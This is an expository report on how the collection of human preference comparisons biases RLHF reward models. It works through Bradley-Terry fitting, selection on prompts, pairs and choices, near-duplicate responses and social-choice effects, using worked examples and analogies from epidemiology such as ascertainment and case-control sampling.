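# How the collection of human feedback shapes what reward models learn

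## How human judgements become a reward model, and what epidemiology adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts an AI system's behaviour using people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Before RLHF, such a model learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. At that stage it reproduces more or less whatever the writing contained, including material that nobody wants from an assistant. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's origin to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a question about grief, but most people who read two answers can say which they like better.

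Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and a set of prompts, which are questions or requests like those a user might type. One or more models write candidate responses to each prompt, and a person reads two of them and picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the choice together form a comparison. The developers use many comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training adjusts the reward model so that it tends to give higher numbers to the responses people chose than to those they rejected. Finally, the original language model, now called the policy, writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

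In this basic form, the reward model replaces human judges in the last stage, scoring a great many responses that nobody has read.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step, in which designers must combine several people's judgements of the same output, for instance by majority vote, before they train the reward model. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, train the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, so they use the same data and have the same problems. RLHF is now only one part of what developers do after the initial training. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Human comparisons matter most for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

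A reward model learns about human preferences largely from the comparisons in its training data, which are a tiny fraction of those people could have made. The data depend on which prompts and pairs were chosen, who judged them, and which labels were discarded. Epidemiologists, who study the distribution and causes of disease in populations, have a similar problem. A disease register doesn't include every case, and how a case came to be recorded affects what one can conclude from it.

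### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption about how choices between two items come about. Write r(x, a) for the reward of response a to prompt x. The assumption is that

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if the reward gap is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 95% if it is 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap equals the log-odds of choosing a over b, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of that choice.

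The model's predictions depend only on the gap between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. The gap measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better that response is. A trivial improvement gets a large gap if every reader notices it, and a very important difference gets a gap of zero if readers are evenly split.

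To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss. For one comparison it is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ).

With a reward gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the higher-scoring response and 1.31 otherwise. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 73 pick response a. For a reward gap d, the average loss is −0.73 log σ(d) − 0.27 log σ(−d), which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.73, or d is about 1. The fitted gap therefore matches the log-odds of the recorded choices. If the 100 people differ from the intended population, the gap will reflect the choices of those 100 people.

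A real dataset seldom has 100 judgements of one pair, so the reward model has to pool information across pairs. It does this using features of the text such as length, tone, formatting and, where it can detect it, correctness. A feature that is consistently correlated with being chosen will raise the score. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of seven preference datasets, that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's preferences. A proxy is a feature that earns reward because it was correlated with approval in the data, whether or not it caused the approval.

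### Four factors behind a recorded comparison

Movva and colleagues describe a preference dataset as a draw from a product of three distributions. With x for the prompt, a and b for the two responses and y for the choice, it reads

P(x, a, b, y) = P(x) · P(a, b | x) · P(y | x, a, b).

The first term is the distribution of prompts. The middle term is the distribution of response pairs for a given prompt, and depends on which models write the responses and with what settings. The last term, P(y | x, a, b), is the distribution of labels for a given pair. It is an average over the raters, although they don't appear in the notation. Replacing half of them with people of different tastes changes the term, even if no individual changes their mind.

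This formula describes judgements as they arise. To describe the judgements that end up in the training data one needs a fourth factor, the inclusion probability π(x, a, b, y), which is the chance that a given possible judgement gets collected and kept. The distribution in the record is then

P(x, a, b, y | recorded) = P(x) · P(a, b | x) · P(y | x, a, b) · π(x, a, b, y) / E[π].

Here E[π] is the average inclusion probability over all possible judgements, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. If π is the same for every judgement, it cancels and the record is a fair sample. Otherwise, some kinds of judgement are more common in the record than among all possible judgements. π can also depend on the person, since some people answer requests for feedback and others never do.

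The mathematics of this fourth factor is older than machine learning. *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment* (Rao, 1984) gives the same expression for data in general. If an event x occurs with probability p(x), and an observer records it with probability w(x), then the recorded events follow w(x)p(x)/E[w(X)]. Rao credits the basic idea to a 1934 paper by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher on how methods of ascertainment affect the estimation of frequencies. *On Weighted Distributions and Applications* (Pyne, 2020) describes Fisher's concept of ascertainment as a mode of sampling that depends on the outcome one wants to analyse.

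Albinism shows how large the effect can be. Because the condition is recessive, two parents can both carry the gene without being albino, and each of their children then has a one in four chance of being albino. A researcher can identify such couples only through an albino child, so the data omit carrier couples whose children all lack the condition. Of sixteen carrier couples with two children each, on average nine have no albino child, six have one, and one has two. A researcher who finds all seven families with an albino child will count eight albino children out of fourteen, or 57%, although the true chance is 25%.

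In that case the inclusion probability is either zero or one, but it can also fall in between. In 1966, Moroccan statisticians asked tourists how long they were staying. The average was 17.8 days among 3,000 tourists in hotels and 9.0 days among 12,321 tourists at border stations, and the officials discarded the hotel figure as suspect. The answers were sound, but the hotel sample overrepresented long stays, because a tourist who stays for two weeks can be interviewed on twice as many days as one who stays for one week. Rao found a similar bias when he asked male students in lecture audiences around the world about their brothers and sisters. Boys made up 60% of the children in their families, because a family with many sons is more likely to have one in the audience. When he excluded the 1,206 students themselves, the share was 50.3%.

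The equation for the inclusion probability is therefore the same for feedback data as in epidemiology. The populations are less alike. A family of carriers exists whether or not a geneticist finds it, whereas a judgement that nobody asked for exists only in the sense that a person would have chosen one way or the other if asked. The boundary between the factors is also partly a matter of convention. If a developer discards near-identical response pairs before anyone reads them, we can count that as part of the response distribution or as part of the inclusion probability, and the recorded data are the same either way. It matters more whether π depends on the choice y or only on the prompt and the responses, because this strongly affects how selection changes the fitted reward.

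### The epidemiologist's terms

Ascertainment is the process by which cases are noticed and recorded. The standard example is an outbreak of a new infection. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015), written during the West African Ebola epidemic, discusses the case-fatality risk, the probability that a case dies of the infection. Surveillance databases mostly record people who seek care, enter hospital or die. If 10 of 1,000 infected people die, and a database records every death but only one in ten survivors, the true risk is 1% but the database gives about 9%. Similarly, if a chatbot's users press a rating button mostly when an answer has annoyed them, the ratings will make its answers look worse than they are.

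Medical writers use "ascertainment bias" in more than one way. The entry on *Ascertainment bias* in the Catalog of Bias, a reference work on errors in health research, defines it as a distortion that arises when some members of the target population are more likely than others to be included in the final results. The entry also applies the term to clinical trials in which the people who assess the outcome know which treatment each patient received. Other authors call this second problem "detection bias", as in the title of *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*. The difference matters for feedback because a rater who knows which company's model wrote a response may judge it differently, which is a problem with the judgement itself rather than with whether it is included. This report uses "ascertainment bias" only in the first sense, with ascertainment meaning the process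 by which a judgement enters the training data.

Selection bias is error that arises when the recorded cases differ systematically from the cases one wants to learn about. For example, doctors might check a screening test's results only in people who tested positive. Every confirmed case of the disease would then have a positive test, so the test would appear to miss nobody, even if some people who tested negative had the disease. Similarly, when developers measure a reward model's accuracy only on comparisons where all raters agreed, the result does not show how accurate the model is where raters disagreed.

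Keeping only complete records can increase the error. *Mapping Preeclampsia Risk Thresholds to Screen-Positive Rates in Routine First-Trimester Screening* audited screening for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, at a single centre where many outcomes were missing. When the auditors counted only pregnancies with a documented outcome, the rate of preeclampsia rose to between four and six times the external benchmarks, because women with complications were the ones whose outcomes were recorded. A developer who keeps only fully completed feedback forms takes a comparable risk.

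Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, use "selection bias" more narrowly. They noticed that many biases with separate names (volunteer bias, nonresponse bias, loss to follow-up) share one causal structure, in which the analyst looks only at cases with a particular value of a collider, a variable that has two or more causes. The classic example is Berkson's bias, which dates from the 1940s. Suppose two unrelated diseases each affect 10% of the population, and a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of them and nobody else. Among patients who have the first disease, 10% also have the second, but all patients who lack the first have the second. The diseases are therefore strongly associated among patients even though they are independent in the population. The direction of the false association depends on how the causes combine. *A potential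 outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) cites Berkson for a positive correlation, whereas this hospital produces a negative one.

Storage in a feedback dataset can be a collider, for example if a product team keeps a comparison only when the user wrote a comment or the two responses differed greatly in length. Even if commenting is unrelated to length difference among all users, every stored pair of similar length comes from a commenter. If commenters are also stricter about factual errors, errors will seem to matter more when responses are similar in length. A reward model can learn this pattern even though it results from the storage rule and not from users' preferences.

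Confounding can occur without selection. It arises when the supposed cause and the outcome share a common cause. In Hernán and colleagues' example, people who carry matches in their pockets get lung cancer more often, because smoking leads to both. In an outbreak, severe illness makes people more likely both to go to hospital and to die, so hospital care can appear to raise the risk of death even where it lowers it. In feedback data, the common cause affects both what a person is shown and what that person prefers. This can easily happen because the same person often writes the prompt and judges the responses. Suppose programmers ask technical questions, which draw responses full of technical terms, and also prefer short answers. The reward model then learns to favour short answers to technical questions. A beginner who asks a technical question will also get a short answer, because of programmers'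 preferences rather than beginners'.

Lipsitch and colleagues say that confounding does not matter if the aim is only to predict. A model that predicts which patients will die can use any association, causal or not, although selection and survivorship can still mislead it. A reward model begins as a predictor of this kind. Suppose that the more accurate response in the training data is usually also the longer one, because a stronger model wrote it, and that people choose for accuracy. Length then predicts their choices well in new pairs from the same source. But developers go on to use the reward model as a target. Once the policy can gain reward by writing more without becoming more accurate, it matters whether people like length itself. This is the main reason to consider confounding in a reward model, even though the model is trained only to predict.

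Misclassification occurs when a recorded label differs from the judgement it is meant to record. Epidemiologists distinguish it from selection. *Studies of prevalence*, a short methodological paper, separates biases in who takes part in a study from biases in how investigators assess the condition. The two can be hard to tell apart. Rao discusses an Indian survey of fertility and mortality in which 1,115 male heads of household reported 1,325 brothers and only 1,014 sisters. The family-size effect that explained the male students could not explain this, because the figure for brothers already left out the men themselves. The excess of males appeared only above the ages of about fifteen to nineteen, and it appeared among sons and daughters too. Rao suggests that perhaps families did not count women who had married and left. If so, the survey included the right families but recorded their members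 incorrectly. In feedback, the corresponding errors include accidental clicks and forms with no option for a tie, which record a preference when the rater is indifferent.

Overlap, which epidemiologists also call positivity, is the condition that every relevant combination of features and raters has some chance of appearing in the data. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) mention a case that lacks it, in which doctors build a risk model on adults and then apply it to children. The data include no children, so no one can learn from them how children differ. Movva and colleagues describe the counterpart for feedback. If both responses in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the dataset cannot measure a preference between the two, however many people label it. They call the features that vary within pairs the dataset's measurable preferences,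 and the features that predict the labels its expressed preferences.

Unlike the other problems, a lack of overlap cannot be fixed by reweighting the data, because there are no relevant data to reweight. The geneticists could correct for the missing albino families because they could use a law of inheritance to calculate how many carrier families to expect with no albino child. There is no comparably precise law of human preference. A reward model will still score a response unlike anything in its training data, and that score will look no different from the others.

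### Which population the reward model should represent

All of these terms assume a target population, meaning the cases one wants to draw conclusions about, so the same answers can be biased for one purpose and sound for another. For the Moroccan tourists, 17.8 days was far too high as an estimate of how long a typical visitor stays. But it was the right kind of number for a hotel manager who wants to know about the guests in the building tonight, and the 9.0 days from the border would have been misleading. Rao concludes in his paper that the population an observed sample represents depends on how the observations were made and on what is wrong or missing in them.

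In medical statistics, Sperrin and colleagues argue that calling a prediction model "validated" is meaningless without naming a population. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates whether a patient with chest pain in an emergency department is having a heart attack. Its developers built it on data from a hospital in Manchester and tested it at other hospitals in the city. Those tests are good evidence of how it performs in Manchester but have limited value for London, and a further test in Australia and New Zealand adds little for anyone in Britain. Calling a preference dataset "biased" or "high-quality" is likewise meaningless without naming a population.

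The central question for a reward model is therefore which prompts, responses and people it is meant to represent. There is no default answer for any of the three.

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, each of which calls for different people. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, which requires people who will reproduce the designers' verdicts. They may supply evidence, either about a fact such as medical accuracy, which calls for doctors, or about what a community thinks, which calls for something like an opinion poll. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public whose decision counts because of who they are, which requires a random or representative sample. If a company tests its raters against its own answers and dismisses those who disagree, this is quality control when the raters are there to extend the designers'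 judgement, but a very direct form of selection on the outcome when they are there to represent the public. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often give only partial reasons for such choices, or none, and recommends settling the role separately for each quality being judged, so that raters might have authority over tone but supply only evidence on accuracy.

A sample of the prompts users type today will contain few requests that could lead to serious harm. A developer who wants the reward model to be reliable on those requests has good reason to collect far more of them than users produce. The collection would then overrepresent them relative to current traffic, but the proportions may still suit the developer's purpose.

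Another problem is that people compare responses written by existing models, but in the last stage of training the reward model has to score responses from a policy that is changing under its influence. Clinical models have a milder version of this problem. Sperrin and colleagues note that doctors always use a model after the data used to test it were collected, so a gap in time remains even when those data come from the right hospital. When a policy is in training, the scores also push it away from the responses that people judged.

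Even a developer with a clear target usually cannot tell from the comparisons alone how far they are from it. *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes*, a paper about who volunteers for genetic research, explains that this normally requires other variables whose distribution is known in both the sample and the population, and that even then the adjustment is imperfect. The paper finds that genetics is a partial exception. Developers collecting feedback therefore need to record which prompts nobody rated and which people declined to answer, because without these records they would have little data for later corrections.

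Two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined illustrate how much the choice of target can matter. In HH-RLHF, a collection that Anthropic published in 2022, responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 percentage points lower, with length held constant. In votes from LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. The prompts, responses and people all differ between the two datasets, so both figures could be right. Developers commonly combine datasets of this kind into one training set. The resulting reward model will reflect some average of the preferences of the paid annotators and the website's visitors, and the weight of each group depends on how many comparisons it happened to supply.

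## When selective collection distorts the reward and when it does not

All preference data are selective, but much of the selection does not distort the learned reward. The effect depends on which variables enter the inclusion probability π(x, a, b, y), and on whether a single reward function can describe people's preferences. If π depends only on the prompt x and the two responses a and b, and the reward model has the right form, selection makes the fit less precise without biasing it. If no single reward function can represent the preferences, the fitted reward depends on how often people compared each pair. If π depends on the choice y, the fitted reward will be wrong however much data the developer collects.

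### Selection on the prompt and the pair

Suppose a developer collects ten times as many comparisons about programming as about cooking, and throws out pairs in which the two responses are nearly identical. Neither decision takes account of which response the person chose. For any given prompt and pair, the inclusion probability is the same whichever response wins, so it cancels. If p is the true probability of choosing a over b, then

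P(a chosen | x, a, b, recorded) = π(x, a, b) · p / [ π(x, a, b) · p + π(x, a, b) · (1 − p) ] = p.

The dataset contains too many programming questions, but the choices within each pair still split in the true proportions.

The same result holds for medical records with missing entries. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* examines studies that analyse only complete records. If completeness depends only on the explanatory variables, such as age or smoking, the regression is asymptotically unbiased, meaning any bias vanishes as the sample grows. This is because the regression describes the outcome separately for each combination of explanatory variables, and within each combination the complete records are representative.

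In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a similar result for reward models. Their conditional preference distribution gives the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses in the data, that one response beats the other. If some reward function reproduces all these probabilities under the Bradley-Terry model, then minimising the usual loss on unlimited data recovers them. This holds for any mix of pairs, but only for pairs that appear in the data.

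With limited data, selection makes estimates less precise. If 73% of people choose a over b, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.07 with 1,000 judgements of that pair and about 0.23 with 100. Both sets of estimates centre on the true value of 1. Comparisons of a with b and b with c are enough to estimate the gap between a and c, because under the Bradley-Terry model the two gaps add up. But the pair with the fewest judgements then limits the precision. With 1,000 judgements of a against b and only ten of b against c, each splitting 73 to 27, the standard error of the gap between a and c is about 0.7, and another million judgements of a against b would hardly reduce it.

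Pukdee and colleagues generalise this idea as connectivity. Two candidate reward functions may disagree by different amounts on the collected comparisons and on the responses one wants to score. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first disagreement to the second across all pairs of candidates. If it is low, two reward functions could fit the data about equally well but score those responses quite differently. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which focus on safety, had low connectivity to the test set and reached 74% and 75% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78%. UltraFeedback's own training data had lower connectivity than SHP but larger reward gaps, and reached 82%. This evidence is only suggestive,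 since the datasets differ in many other ways and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

The cancellation above depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. The first is that the people who judge a pair are a fair sample of the target population. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state this in the language of causal inference. They show that developers can identify reward differences from observed choices if the recorded label is the one the person would give to that pair, there is no confounding, and there is overlap. They replace full overlap with a weaker requirement about combinations of underlying features, because almost all possible text responses never appear, which makes full overlap impossible.

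The other condition is that the reward model has the right form. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) explains that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Suppose such a model ignores the prompt and has only one feature, whether the response is long. On essay prompts 70% of people choose the long response, and on factual questions 30% do. If essays supply half the comparisons, the model gives length no reward. If they supply 80%, long responses win 62% of the time and the model gives them a bonus of 0.49. If they supply 20%, it gives them a penalty of 0.49. A model with separate length terms for the two kinds of prompt would learn a bonus of 0.85 for essays and a penalty of 0.85 for factual questions in all three datasets.

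Real reward models take the prompt as input, and a large neural network can learn an interaction as simple as this one. But a more flexible network doesn't help when people disagree in ways that a single score can't represent.

### Preferences that one reward function cannot represent

The Bradley-Terry model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. A mixed population can break this rule even if every member is perfectly consistent.

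Suppose that 60% of people rank three responses A over B over C, and the other 40% rank them B over C over A. Then 60% choose A over both B and C, and everyone chooses B over C. The log-odds are 0.41 for A over B and infinite for B over C. The log-odds of A over C are also 0.41, although they should be the sum of the other two, which is infinite.

The fit has to compromise, and calculus shows how. Let w(i, j) be the share of comparisons between responses i and j, and p(i, j) the probability that i wins. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to r(i) to zero gives

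Σⱼ w(i, j) · σ( r(i) − r(j) ) = Σⱼ w(i, j) · p(i, j).

The left-hand side is how often the fitted model predicts that i wins, and the right-hand side is how often i wins in the data. The fitted model therefore matches each response's overall win rate, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong.

If all three pairs are equally common, the average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. B gets the highest reward, about 0.31 above A, although 60% of people prefer A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when developers pick pairs uniformly at random, the fitted reward ranks responses by average win rate, which is known as the Borda count after an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the more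 general case in which both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. The reward then ranks responses by their win rate against a random draw from that distribution. They trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did so independently.

Now suppose that the A–B pair is k times as common as each of the other two. A still wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins (0.4k + 1)/(k + 1) of its own, which falls from 70% when k is 1 to 60% when k is 2. At that point A and B have equal rewards, and if A–B pairs are more than twice as common as each other pair, A scores highest. The people and their rankings are the same throughout. (Raw win rates settle the order of A and B here because both meet C equally often. In general, a response's reward also depends on how strong its opponents were.)

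| Comparison | Share of people | Fitted model, all pairs equally common | Fitted model, A–B pairs four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 55% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 81% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 79% |

Collecting more A–B pairs brings the prediction for that pair closer to the truth and makes both of the other predictions worse.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this kind of dependence is unavoidable. If the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gets even one pair wrong, another mix of the same responses produces a different reward function. The proof relies on the fact that the fitted model must match each response's overall win rate in the data. Suppose the model misjudges how often y beats y′, and y′ then becomes more common in the data while all other responses become rarer. The misjudged pair now has more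 influence on y's win rate, so the old reward function predicts that rate incorrectly and the new fit has to differ from it. Munos and colleagues point out that this affects developers who alternate between collecting comparisons and training. Each new policy produces different responses, so a reward model from one round will not match the one that the next round's data would produce, even if people's preferences stay the same.

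When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, the reward model learns the Bradley-Terry model closest to the recorded preferences, where the pairs that people compared most often count most toward closeness. This follows from the form of the expected loss. According to Pukdee and colleagues, that loss is a constant plus an average, over the pairs in the data, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the recorded choice probability and the fitted one, with each pair weighted by its frequency. The divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

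The authors tested this on two synthetic sets of preferences. Both sets have the same closest Bradley-Terry model, but only one satisfies the Bradley-Terry assumption. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned reward was close to the predicted target in both cases. The average error in the choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points where the assumption held and 6.6 where it failed. Much of the error in the second case comes from the form of the model, and more data of the same kind would not remove that part.

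Siththaranjan and colleagues show how the mix matters in HH-RLHF, a dataset of real comparisons with two halves. Raters chose the more helpful response in one half and the less harmful response in the other, but the instruction they followed is not an input to the reward model. The researchers use the term hidden context for any information that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input. They trained one model on each half and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. On ordinary questions, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, while the combined model was right 68% of the time.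 The number of comparisons of each kind in this dataset partly determines how strongly the reward model resists jailbreaks.

Such results don't establish which reward function is right. In the example with A, B and C, one can defend ranking either A or B first. A beats each alternative by a majority, but 40% of people rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones, and that critics object to its tendency to reward blandness. They also note that many developers replace split judgements with the majority verdict before fitting. The rule then becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, and A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF agrees with majority verdicts if a single person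 labels each comparison. That assumption resembles common practice, but a reward model that pools many such comparisons by their features is again fitting a 60/40 split.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how much people value each response on average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so estimating this average is not a reliable way to avoid the choice. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The few students who need the information would benefit a great deal from it, but their choice counts for no more than anyone else's.

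So when one reward function can't represent the preferences, the developer has to specify a reference mix of comparisons as well as a target population. The developer might choose the mix of responses that users will see, or one that gives equal weight to each meaningfully different answer. If no one planned which pairs to collect, the developer has in effect unknowingly chosen whatever mix the data contain.

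Giving up the single score can reduce this dependence. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which takes both responses as inputs and predicts how likely each is to win. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it learns each pair's probability separately, regardless of how often the pair appears. They then look for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares the two approaches by their worst-case ratio of the best average satisfaction a policy could achieve to the satisfaction it does achieve. For the method of Munos and colleagues, this ratio has the same bound for any distribution of comparison pairs. For standard RLHF, depending on how developers sample the pairs, it can grow exponentially with how sharply people's choices follow their preferences, or even be unbounded. These worst-case ratios are a poor guide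 to typical losses. With limited data, a preference model also depends on which pairs people compared, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge.

### Near-duplicate responses

The mix of comparisons can change without anyone intending it. Language models often write the same answer in slightly different words, so one substantive answer may appear many times in the data and another only once.

Suppose we add a copy of C to the three responses in the example, and people who compare the two copies split evenly. With all pairs equally common, B's average win rate rises from 0.7 to 0.8 because it now has two opponents that it always beats, while A's stays at 0.6. For A to score highest, A–B pairs must now be more than four times as common as each of the other pairs, up from twice as common. In general, with m copies of C, the threshold is 2m. Copies of A have the opposite effect. With four copies of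 A, one B, one C and all pairs equally common, each copy of A has an average win rate of 0.54, against 0.52 for B. Duplicates can therefore change which response gets the highest reward, even though they add no information about what people want.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard estimator has this weakness in general. They call an estimator robust to approximate clones if adding a response very close to an existing one changes the fitted rewards only slightly. The standard estimator is not robust in this sense, even when the data contain the exact choice probability for every pair of responses.

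Their remedy is to weight each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the data, and the loss for each pair is multiplied by the weights of both responses. In one illustration, three points at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth point is added near the third, those two share a total of 0.42, while the others change only to 0.34 and 0.24. They prove that the weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones, provided that people's rewards change smoothly across the space. Its rewards rank responses by a weighted average win rate. In the example with A, B and C, two copies of C would share the weight that C had alone, and the rewards of A and B would not change.

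Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. Under the standard method, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but descriptions of art overtook them when the authors added near-duplicates. Under the weighted method, the average rewards barely changed. The study shows that duplicates can change a reward model's ranking in a plausible setting, but not how often they do, since it used one prompt, simulated annotators and a dataset built to reveal the problem, as the authors acknowledge.

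Halpern and colleagues point out that the weighted method's guarantee depends on the chosen measure of similarity and the chosen space of possible responses. Two answers that differ by a single "not" may be close together in a space of word meanings, although readers would judge them very differently. Even with ideal weights, B would still score above A in the example with equally common pairs. The method prevents accidental repetition from affecting the result, but it does not determine how to weigh a majority against a large minority.

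### Selection on the choice itself

So far, the inclusion probability has not depended on which response won. Now let s1 be the probability that a judgement enters the data if the first response wins, and s0 the probability if the second one wins. As before, p is the true probability that the first response wins. By Bayes' rule,

P(first wins | recorded) = s1 · p / [ s1 · p + s0 · (1 − p) ].

Dividing this by the probability that the second response wins gives the odds, (s1/s0) · p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms,

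observed log-odds = true log-odds + ln(s1/s0).

Suppose that people are evenly split between long and short answers, but 60% of the judgements favouring the long answer are kept and only 40% of those favouring the short one. This might happen if reviewers suspect that people who choose short answers have not read the long ones. Of 1,000 judgements, 500 favour each answer, so 300 are kept for the long answer and 200 for the short one. The long answer wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, although the true value is zero.

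More data only make the developer more certain of a length preference that the population doesn't have. With 100 recorded comparisons, a 95% confidence interval for the length bonus runs from about 0.01 to 0.81. With 10,000, it runs from 0.37 to 0.45.

A bonus of 0.41 reverses the ranking of every pair in which 50% to 60% of people prefer the short answer. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model mainly needs to rank responses correctly, since the goal is to find the best one. By that standard, the bonus does harm only where people are closely divided.

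Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A developer who keeps 1% of judgements, regardless of which answer won, gets no bias from this source. One who keeps 99% of the judgements favouring long answers and 66% of those favouring short ones gets the full 0.41. The response rate alone therefore doesn't show whether selection has biased the reward.

The developer also cannot find the error by studying the recorded choices, because a population that prefers long answers 60% of the time, with equal inclusion probabilities, would produce the same data. Testing on held-out comparisons does not help if they come from the same collection process. They contain the same excess of wins for long answers, so a reward model with the false bonus will predict them better than one without it. The theorem of Pukdee and colleagues does not protect against this error either, because the fit recovers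 the preferences in the recorded data, which are already distorted here.

Selection on the choice can also create the misfit described earlier, even when the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose there are short, medium and long answers, people are indifferent among all three, and judgements are kept 60% of the time when the longer answer wins and 40% otherwise. The longer answer then wins 60% of the kept comparisons for every pair. But a reward function that puts medium 0.41 above short and long 0.41 above medium must put long 0.81 above short, which predicts a win rate of 69%. No single reward function fits all three pairs, so the result depends on how often each pair is compared. If all three are equally common, the fitted gap between long and short is about 0.54. If nobody compares long with short, the gap is 0.81.

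Economists found the same formula when they studied how people choose among products or means of transport. They call the design choice-based sampling. *A Data Fusion Approach for Ride-sourcing Demand Estimation* (2022), for example, corrects its model of travellers' choices by including the logarithm of the ratio of each option's share in the sample to its share in the population. *Revisiting McFadden's correction factor for sampling of alternatives* (2021) describes a related correction that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, for analysts who keep only some of the options a person could have chosen. They add to each option's value the logarithm of the probability of drawing that reduced set if the person had chosen that option. With two options, the difference between the two added terms has the same form as ln(s1/s0).

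### Why case-control studies can select on the outcome

Epidemiologists routinely select people by outcome, though this looks like a bad way to sample. In a case-control study, they recruit most or all of the people who have a disease and only a small fraction of those who don't. For a rare disease, this is far cheaper than following a whole population.

In a hypothetical population, 200 of 100,000 people exposed to a chemical fall ill, compared with 100 of 100,000 unexposed people, so the odds of illness are about twice as high with exposure. A study recruits all 300 patients and 1% of the healthy people, 998 of them exposed and 999 unexposed. In the study, 17% of the exposed participants are ill, compared with 0.2% of exposed people in the population. But the odds are 200/998 for the exposed and 100/999 for the unexposed, and their ratio is still about 2. The selection adds ln(100), or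 about 4.6, to the log-odds in both groups, and this cancels when we subtract one from the other.

*Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* derives the general result. In a logistic regression, the log-odds of disease are α + βX, where X is the exposure. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the log-odds in the sample are α + ln(π(1)/π(0)) + βX, where π(1) and π(0) are the inclusion probabilities for people with and without the disease. The extra term changes the intercept α, which gives the baseline risk, but not the slope β, which gives the effect of exposure. If the researchers know the ratio π(1)/π(0) because they designed the sampling, they can recover α too.

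The argument holds only if the ratio is the same for everyone. *Bias due to differential participation in case-control studies* covers studies where it differs. Suppose all patients take part in a study of smoking, along with 60% of the healthy non-smokers but only 40% of the healthy smokers. Smokers are then underrepresented among the controls, so the estimated odds ratio for smoking is 1.5 times its true value, for example 3 instead of 2. On the log scale the error is 0.41, the same size as the false length bonus, and it arises in the same way.

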